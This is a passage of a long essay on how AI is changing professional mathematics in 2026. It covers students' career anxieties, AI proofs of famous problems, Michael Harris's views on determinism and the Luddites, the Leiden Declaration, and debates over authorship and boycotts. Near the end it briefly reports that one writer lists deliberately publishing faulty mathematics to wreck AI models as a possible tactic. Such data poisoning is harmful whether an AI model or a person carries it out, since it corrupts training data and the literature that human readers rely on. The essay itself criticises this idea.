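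"Piracy" is too strong a word, because an open project invites anyone to contribute and the team still has its code. But the students permanently lost the chance to learn by finishing the formalization of a hard theorem themselves, and to list that work on job applications. Harris quotes the philosopher Fenner Tanswell, who describes a worst case in which rival companies' agents complete every open project so quickly that people can no longer contribute.

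Kevin Buzzard, a professor at Imperial College London, reacted very differently when a company overtook him. He was leading a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem when an internal Anthropic model finished first, in September. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard congratulates the company and then goes through the mathematics. Anthropic had formalized a version of the original 1990s argument, while Buzzard was working on a more modern proof, which still remained to be formalized. As an established professor, he will also not lose his job over this, so he can be more relaxed than a doctoral student who loses two years of a five-year degree.

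Harris quotes Buzzard on a colleague at Imperial who was surprised to learn that some graduate students paid $200 a month for the best AI models, and thought they were crazy. Buzzard replied that any PhD student who was *not* paying was crazy. He had also heard that Harvard was giving its mathematics PhD students, postdocs and faculty free access to Anthropic's Claude Fable.

This may well be right as advice to one student. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, told Understanding AI that he pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, which he uses to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. He decides on the project and the method first, because he wants the machine "to work on my ideas".

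If everyone follows the advice, the tool stops giving any one student an advantage, and students have to pay for it just to keep up. At $2,400 a year, that is a lot to take out of a stipend. Harris says that industry is having academics "frog-marched" into subscriptions. Harvard's students don't have to pay under its arrangement, but students at poorer universities have to find the money themselves. Some could earn the money to pay AI companies by working for them, training models through Handshake.

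### What students and junior researchers said

In June, Harris wrote that students who were training to be mathematicians because they liked it were asking whether the path had "a human future". Some had been asking for years. A tenth grader who commented on his 2023 post had been staying up until two in the morning to study elliptic curves, and asked, "Is all that useless?" The student wanted to know whether machines could ever replace mathematicians, even if it took longer than a lifetime, and was not worried about finding work.

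By the summer of 2026 people were talking more about careers. A mathematician interviewed by Fortune (2026) called the change very unsettling, "especially for junior mathematicians". Avigad told Understanding AI that people early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. Baker wrote in September that students and untenured faculty were "freaking out", and that he understood why. The forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, from the same month, says that senior researchers were leaving for AI companies. These are mostly older people's reports about younger ones, and none is based on a systematic survey of students.

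Some students were more hopeful. In *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI*, Evan Tsingos (2026), a Harvard undergraduate in physics and mathematics, wrote that the previous weeks had been tumultuous but also exciting to follow so closely. He argues that people will need mathematics for as long as they need to understand the world. That is a good reason to take a degree in it, but someone finishing a doctorate can't tell from it whether a university will hire her.

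The anxiety stems from a practical problem with training. Supervisors usually start students on new but manageable problems, and AI systems are now good at these. Baker's colleague Josephine Yu told him that students need time and space to struggle, and that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described a worst case at a meeting of about 40 people that OpenAI hosted in August. According to the Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*, AI would produce so much advanced research that there would be little reason to keep human experts, and their expertise would die out. Litt thinks this outcome is unlikely but wants mathematicians to act now.

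Hiring has become harder as well. Committees have long judged candidates by the journals that published them. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI did. He agrees with that policy, but points out that a publication is then weaker evidence of the named author's ability. This affects new PhDs more than senior mathematicians, who built their reputations before the change.

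Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, argues that mathematicians should put their effort into how they hire, publish and train students, because they control these far more than they control trillion-dollar companies. A department could, for example, decide to hire people for explaining mathematics well, though it would still need its university to fund the post.

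### After the Riemann hypothesis

Harris wrote in June that when mathematicians imagine becoming obsolete, "the point of no return" is often an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By then an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's well-known unit distance conjecture, about arrangements of points in the plane. A larger result followed on September 8, when OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents ran on a model that was not available to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

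On October 6 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Wendy Grossman (2026) notes in *Mathslopapocalypse* that the company withdrew three and revised 14 within a day. Calegari calls the papers "atrociously written" but the release a watershed. Tsingos reports that the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin found solutions in the release to every problem he was working on.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. Kit Yates (2026) says in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. A day later, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid, according to Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Clay Mathematics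 Institute has not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize. Irenie Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Harris wrote his June, July and August essays before these autumn results, and some of his claims depended on machines being weaker. In June he quoted Andrew Blumberg, an organizer of First Proof, who warned that machines have no reputation to protect and can produce wrong proofs endlessly. That is still a problem for papers in ordinary prose, as OpenAI's withdrawals show, but readers can trust a proof that passes Lean without trusting whoever produced it.

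Harris also took comfort in small projects that use AI without commercial products, such as one that ran a hundred-line program on a laptop. Such projects can still produce good mathematics, but they are a less convincing alternative now that the most famous results have come from models that only AI companies can run.

Harris's argument about understanding did not assume that machines would be weak at mathematics. The nightmare he described in June was a correct proof too long for anyone to learn from, and the November proof fits that description for now. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that a proof must by definition give people insight, so mathematics is not under threat. Harris argues similarly in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, where he calls "a mathematics without mathematicians" absurd because he regards mathematics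 as a human practice. But defining mathematics this way does not protect jobs, because a university president who accepts that only people do mathematics can still decide to save money by paying for less of it.

Mathematicians still have work to do. After OpenAI constructed a new kind of infinite group in the summer, the mathematicians Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom quickly wrote a paper that simplified the result and built on it. Litt, despite his worst case, has imagined a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides to explain them, and he thinks mathematicians would immediately start asking questions there and continue until they understood the answers. Calegari says that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures in his own field, would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry. These examples concern whether mathematicians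 would have something worth doing, but they don't show who would pay for it, and Harris's older worry about superfluous people has become more pressing in that respect as the machines have improved.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, has expected since 1999 that mathematicians' work will one day consist mostly of learning to operate theorem-proving machines and looking for uses for the results. Harris says that for his purposes this is the same as having no mathematicians. The two outcomes are very different for a graduate student, because Gowers's operators would have salaries. Treating them as the same makes sense only if the thing worth saving is the freedom to work a problem out for oneself, and students who need a job may not be able to put that first.

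By July Harris himself was no longer relying on the machines' limits. He wrote in Silicon Reckoner that he had been thinking up questions that he found interesting and believed current models could answer, if he could overcome his "moral repugnance" at using them. A tenured professor can choose not to ask a model such questions with little harm to his career, but a doctoral student who made the same choice would be competing for jobs with people who had used the models.

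## Luddites, inevitability and the case for deciding collectively

A doctoral student who refuses to use AI falls behind only because other students use it. Harris wants mathematicians to make such choices together, and he thinks the main obstacle is a common belief that they have no choice.

### Weather and boardrooms

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own momentum and that society can only adapt. In his Silicon Reckoner post on the Luddites, Harris quotes the historian Merritt Roe Smith, who distinguished a hard version from a soft one. Hard determinists see technology as completely independent of social constraints. Soft determinists agree that technology drives social change but think it also responds to social pressure, so they can consistently support collective efforts to influence it, such as petitions.

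Harris hears the hard version in how his colleagues talk. In 2023 he took notes on a three-day National Academies workshop about AI and mathematical reasoning, and graded the talks on five criteria, including democracy and "cluefulness". He recalled in Silicon Reckoner in July 2026 that the mathematicians did badly because most of them described AI as something that had happened to mathematics, like the weather. That same month he attended the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. All but one of the speakers on its "AI for Math" panel had signed the Leiden Declaration, but he found that they too treated AI as a natural phenomenon. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* he argues instead that AI results from decisions a tiny group of very rich people make about society and its resources.

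His example from Terence Tao does not quite support the charge. Tao had written that he saw no reason why a certain kind of automation would not be achievable "as technology advances". Harris italicized those words in his Silicon Reckoner reply and complained that Tao made technology sound like a self-driving tank. But Tao was making a forecast, which can be correct whether executives or impersonal forces bring the result about. Harris has a better point about what such sentences leave out, since readers who hear only that technology advances are less likely to ask who is paying for it and why. He suggested that anyone applying for a grant to mechanize mathematics should have to state how much energy and water the project would use.

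A mathematician acting alone would find a decision by OpenAI's executives about as hard to stop as a storm. Harris needs to show that a large group could do better, and the Luddites are the best-known group that tried.

### Two stories about the Luddites

In the usual story, the Luddites were moderately skilled workers who thought they could stop progress by smashing machines. The novelist C. P. Snow had this story in mind when he called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites". Harris assumes Kevin Buzzard also had it in mind when he told Harris on his blog that he was being a luddite.

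Harris prefers the account of the Luddites in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*. Thompson's machine breakers believed that a few employers were robbing them of rights that custom and law had long guaranteed to their trade. They pictured their mythical leader, Ned Ludd, as an executioner who acted "by unanimous vote of the Trade". They had public support in the Midlands and the West Riding of Yorkshire, and thousands of small masters shared their hostility to the factories. On this reading, they were defending control over the work that gave them a living and an identity, and Harris wants mathematicians to do the same.

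Many people take the Luddites' defeat as proof that resistance to technology is futile. Harris encountered this view at a discussion of "embodied AI" at the New York Psychoanalytic Institute, where he asked why a process the speakers considered inevitable should escape democratic oversight. A historian answered by describing Gandhi's campaign for handloom weaving as noble but futile. Harris says his newsletter came out of five years of wondering why one defeat should mean the next attempt must also fail.

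He is right that it doesn't. The Luddites' defeat is also poor evidence for hard determinism. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and the government sent troops against the Luddites, which would have been unnecessary if nobody could have stopped mechanization. But the defeat does show that a trade can lose to people with more power even when it has custom and local opinion on its side.

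A second objection is that successful resistance would protect a few people and leave everyone else worse off. Timothy Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, imagines a world in which machines have solved many problems, computers have checked the solutions, and a chatbot can explain them in as much detail as anyone wants. He would be sad to lose the way of life that has sustained him for forty years, but he is uneasy about resisting such a world on the grounds that "a tiny fraction of the world's population gets huge pleasure" from solving problems the slow way.

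Cheap cloth benefited everyone who bought clothes, whereas most theorems in pure mathematics have few users outside the profession. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, argues in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that the public benefits from mathematicians mainly because they teach students and explain their subject. Chu concludes that lowering the cost of theorems would not compensate the public for losing mathematicians. This is a good answer for most of pure mathematics, but it would not apply to results that engineers or doctors need.

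Gowers also agrees with Harris more than his objection suggests. He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills every mathematician and leaves the libraries intact. Reviving the subject would take decades, because nobody would know what to do with the books. He fears that AI could have the same effect more slowly, if people no longer had a reason to spend years becoming experts. He thinks mathematicians should try very hard to prevent this. Unlike Harris, though, he would give up the custom of crediting theorems to particular people.

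### "Who decides?"

Harris called his talk at the January 2025 Joint Mathematics Meetings in Seattle "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?" The organizers had made AI the meeting's official theme. Harris said beforehand that he wanted to point out the implications of AI that Tao had not mentioned.

The question in his title has at least two possible answers. At the Psychoanalytic Institute he asked for democratic oversight, which would give the decision to the public. The profession could instead set its own rules, much as Thompson's Luddites voted as a trade. The public and the profession could easily disagree. Voters might want quick results from the machines, or might not care whether a number theorist enjoys her work. Gowers's point about a tiny fraction of the population is therefore a stronger objection to letting the profession decide than to letting the public decide.

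Harris has also publicized resistance by people in other fields. In July 2025 he posted a message from SUD-IDÉES, a union at Sorbonne University, whose French title means "Work with an 'AI'? I would prefer not to!" The title quotes Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who politely declines his employer's tasks. Later that year, in *A French resistance is regrouping*, Harris translated part of a manifesto by 300 scientists in Toulouse. Nearly 1,500 students, teachers and staff in French education had signed it, declaring their conscientious objection to generative AI in their institutions. They objected to the energy and materials it consumes, to uses such as disinformation, and to the power it gives a few companies. Their argument about labor concerned factory workers and people doing online "click work" more than professors.

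### Drafting the Leiden Declaration

The largest collective effort that Harris has joined began in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists from ten countries met there to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Sixteen of them, including Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they published on June 2. They did not ask for a ban on AI. Their main recommendations were:

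- Mathematicians should disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for correctness, credit earlier work, and consider whether they need a commercial system at all.
- Mathematical organizations and funders should insist on peer review, oppose training on authors' work without consent, support laboratories that are independent of industry, and give mathematicians legal help when they negotiate with companies.
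- Governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.
- Companies that work with mathematicians should meet the profession's standards and let employees speak openly about corporate policies.

The International Mathematical Union, which organizes the congress and awards the Fields Medals, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Harris counted more than 3,300 signers at the end of July, and the declaration's *Signatories* page has since listed 4,443. By July 31 no signer had listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation, and Harris deduced that the industry was hostile. But an employee who agrees with the declaration might still hesitate to put her company's name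 under a document that criticizes the company.

Several passages of the Declaration concern labor. It says that the threats often fall hardest on students and early-career mathematicians. It warns that institutions might start to reward AI use for its own sake in hiring and funding, which would disadvantage people who lack access to the systems or refuse to use them. It also notes that companies are offering lucrative work at a time of "precarious academic employment", and that tight university budgets push researchers into collaborations on unequal terms. But none of the recommendations asks a university to protect posts or admit more students. Harris reads the Declaration as a defense of unalienated labor, but its practical advice is mostly about publishing, credit and independence from industry.

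The working group had to reach consensus among people who disagreed, which Ochigame told Gizmodo "tested everyone's patience". Harris (2026) mentions long discussions about the scope of the text among authors whose relations to AI were "extremely varied", but doesn't say who conceded what. He probably conceded something on formal proof. The text advises authors to provide formal proofs where feasible, and suggests that organizations might insist on formal verification when appropriate. Two months later Harris wrote that formalizing mathematical research is almost always "stultifying and a waste of time". The advice on choosing tools also looks like a compromise, since it accommodates both people who refuse AI and people who pay for it every month.

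### Who counts as an author

The drafters also wrote that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". This passage has caused the clearest disagreement. Credit matters to Harris's argument about work because it is what people in a gift economy receive in return for their contributions.

Gowers attended the Leiden workshop and is glad the Declaration exists, but he had not signed it by the end of July, partly because of authorship. If an AI system read the literature, picked a problem, solved it and formalized the solution, a human would have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers thinks this has already happened with the unit distance conjecture, where people explained the machine's solution very well but nobody claimed it as their own. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, told Harris he would not endorse the Declaration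 either, for the same reason.

Harris replies that reasoning alone cannot settle who is an author, because authorship is a social convention and people change conventions by political means. His examples from particle physics support him. In 1994 the scientists running DØ, a detector at Fermilab near Chicago, required anyone who wanted to be an author to work twelve hours a week on a range of tasks. Nobody could deduce that figure from the nature of authorship. Harris himself thinks an author must intend to be one, so if a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. He adds that nobody proposed blaming the tank for the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, though the courts spent decades deciding who was responsible.

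A convention can still have good reasons behind it, and Harris gives some. They support denying credit to the machine, but they don't show that a human must receive it. Harris reads Gowers as wanting AI systems to be eligible as authors, but Gowers's post points more toward theorems with no author. Gowers compares them to stars, most of which have no name. No machine would then get credit, and nobody would have to pretend that a person had found the proof. Gowers would give most of the credit to whoever digested the proof and explained it so that others could learn from it. Harris, who thinks understanding is what mathematicians really produce, could accept much of this.

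In Philadelphia Harris told Hales he was thinking of stating in his future papers that nobody may formalize them. He knew he could not enforce this, and compared himself to the Lenape, whose treaty with William Penn did not protect their land. He wanted to show that people can make decisions about the future of mathematics. By Harris's account, which is the only one, Hales called the idea irresponsible and suggested that such an example could eventually lead to collapsing bridges and crashing planes. Hales later explained that he had not meant this literally, and mentioned serious software bugs.

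Harris is right that the danger from an unformalized paper in number theory is remote. The conflict between his condition and his own principles is a harder problem. The condition would restrict a number theorist who wants to formalize one of his theorems in order to understand it as much as it would restrict a company, even though she belongs to the community he gave the theorem to.

### Total opposition and a moratorium

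Some mathematicians want much more than the Leiden drafters asked for. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Max Weinreich argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics. He wrote his first draft in late July, soon after Ronnie Cheng and two colleagues reported an experiment with an AI system called Danus. Cheng had given it the project behind his finished but unreleased paper on matroids, a topic in combinatorics. Danus solved the problem and wrote up an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's version. Weinreich considers writing an irreplaceable part of understanding a proof, so a machine that produces whole papers alarms him more than one that finds counterexamples.

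Weinreich also uses the word "determinism", but he means the belief that mathematicians will need AI to stay current. He attributes it to both Tao and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist who stopped taking graduate students and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. This belief is more modest than hard determinism. It could be true simply because hiring committees reward people who publish more, and committees can change what they reward. Weinreich's most practical proposals are for departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions.

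Chu calls for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems, and for a boycott of AI companies. In her view, the companies took value from mathematicians' papers and textbooks and are now using it to make mathematicians' jobs worse. She would also limit the number of papers a person may publish each year, so that people gain less by mass-producing them. She asks colleagues not to pollute the literature with machine-made mathematics, but undercuts her own proposals by listing, as a possible tactic, deliberately publishing faulty mathematics to wreck the models, since human readers would have to use that literature too. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) agrees with Chu that the profession's power lies in refereeing and hiring, but not with her refusal to negotiate with the companies.

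Harris welcomed both writers in *News, rumors, gossip* as evidence that he was no longer the only mathematician criticizing AI in public. He summarized their positions there but did not adopt either total opposition or the moratorium. He had also heard that at least five young participants at the Utah conference thought colleagues who joined AI companies deserved to be shamed. Harris said he could see an argument for shaming them, but he had never been able to bring himself to shame even mathematicians who went to hedge funds.

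About 150 mathematicians emailed Weinreich in the six weeks after he first circulated his essay, and the Association for Human Mathematics grew out of their response. More than 100 people launched it on September 9, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, and by late September the association had about 700 members. Harris published his post in August, before the launch.

A more moderate statement attracted many more signatories. Tao (2026) announced the statement, by 25 Fields medalists including himself, on September 11 and invited others to sign. The medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but described a "severe misalignment" between the companies and mathematicians, because the companies treat famous problems as benchmarks while mathematicians solve them to understand. By late September, according to Weinreich, 8,000 people had endorsed it, nearly twice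 as many as the Leiden list has shown. On September 21 nine leading mathematicians set up a group to advise the companies directly, the kind of cooperation that Weinreich and Chu reject.

### Abstaining alone

None of these texts binds a company. The Leiden drafters acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions, and Harris wrote in June that the work of getting the principles respected was only beginning. OpenAI has cited the Declaration while arguing that naming a human author for a machine-generated proof would be misleading. The company also released its October papers without waiting for journal review.

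Gowers thinks mathematicians have more power than the Declaration suggests, because the companies want to impress them. When mathematicians say that a system can't do something, the companies try to make it do that. This gives mathematicians real influence, but it mostly makes the systems more capable. Mathematicians who wanted to slow the companies down would have to stop telling them what their systems can't do.

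Rules within the profession are easier to enforce, and they could also help people who abstain. Suppose that 100 equally good candidates apply for ten posts, ten of them abstain from using AI, and the committee counts papers and always prefers those who use it. None of the abstainers gets a post. If universities reserve two of the ten posts for abstainers, each abstainer has a 20% chance, against about 9% for each of the other 90 candidates, which gives more people a reason to abstain. Once 20 people abstain, everyone has a 10% chance and the advantage disappears. Reserving a fifth of the posts would therefore allow about a fifth of the candidates to abstain without being at a disadvantage, which fits Weinreich's hope that human mathematicians will "at least persist as a minority".

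The scheme works only if committees can tell who has abstained. Chu concedes that people can lie, that abstainers lose out to those who use the models, and that a worldwide ban is unlikely to succeed. She defends her position because she thinks it is morally right and wants to widen the range of views that people take seriously. She says that if nothing changes, she and most of the doctoral students she talks to will leave mathematics, and those who stay will suffer the consequences.

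Harris had doubts of his own that summer. In the July post he wrote that he was trying to make peace with the idea that his profession's future depended on dealing with people who, by ordinary moral standards, belonged in prison. He recalled eating New York pizza in the 1980s, when the Mafia controlled the cheese. He had felt no guilt about it, because "it is what it is". He wrote that mathematics had been a refuge from that sort of cynicism, but perhaps it would not always be one, and perhaps that would be all right. He was being at least partly ironic, but the phrase also treats the situation as something people can't change. In a footnote he admitted that he had used ChatGPT to find one of the post's references.

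By August, people at the Utah conference were in effect asking Harris how to join the resistance. He had lunch there on August 11 with four colleagues, all of whom subscribed to commercial AI services and used them in their research.
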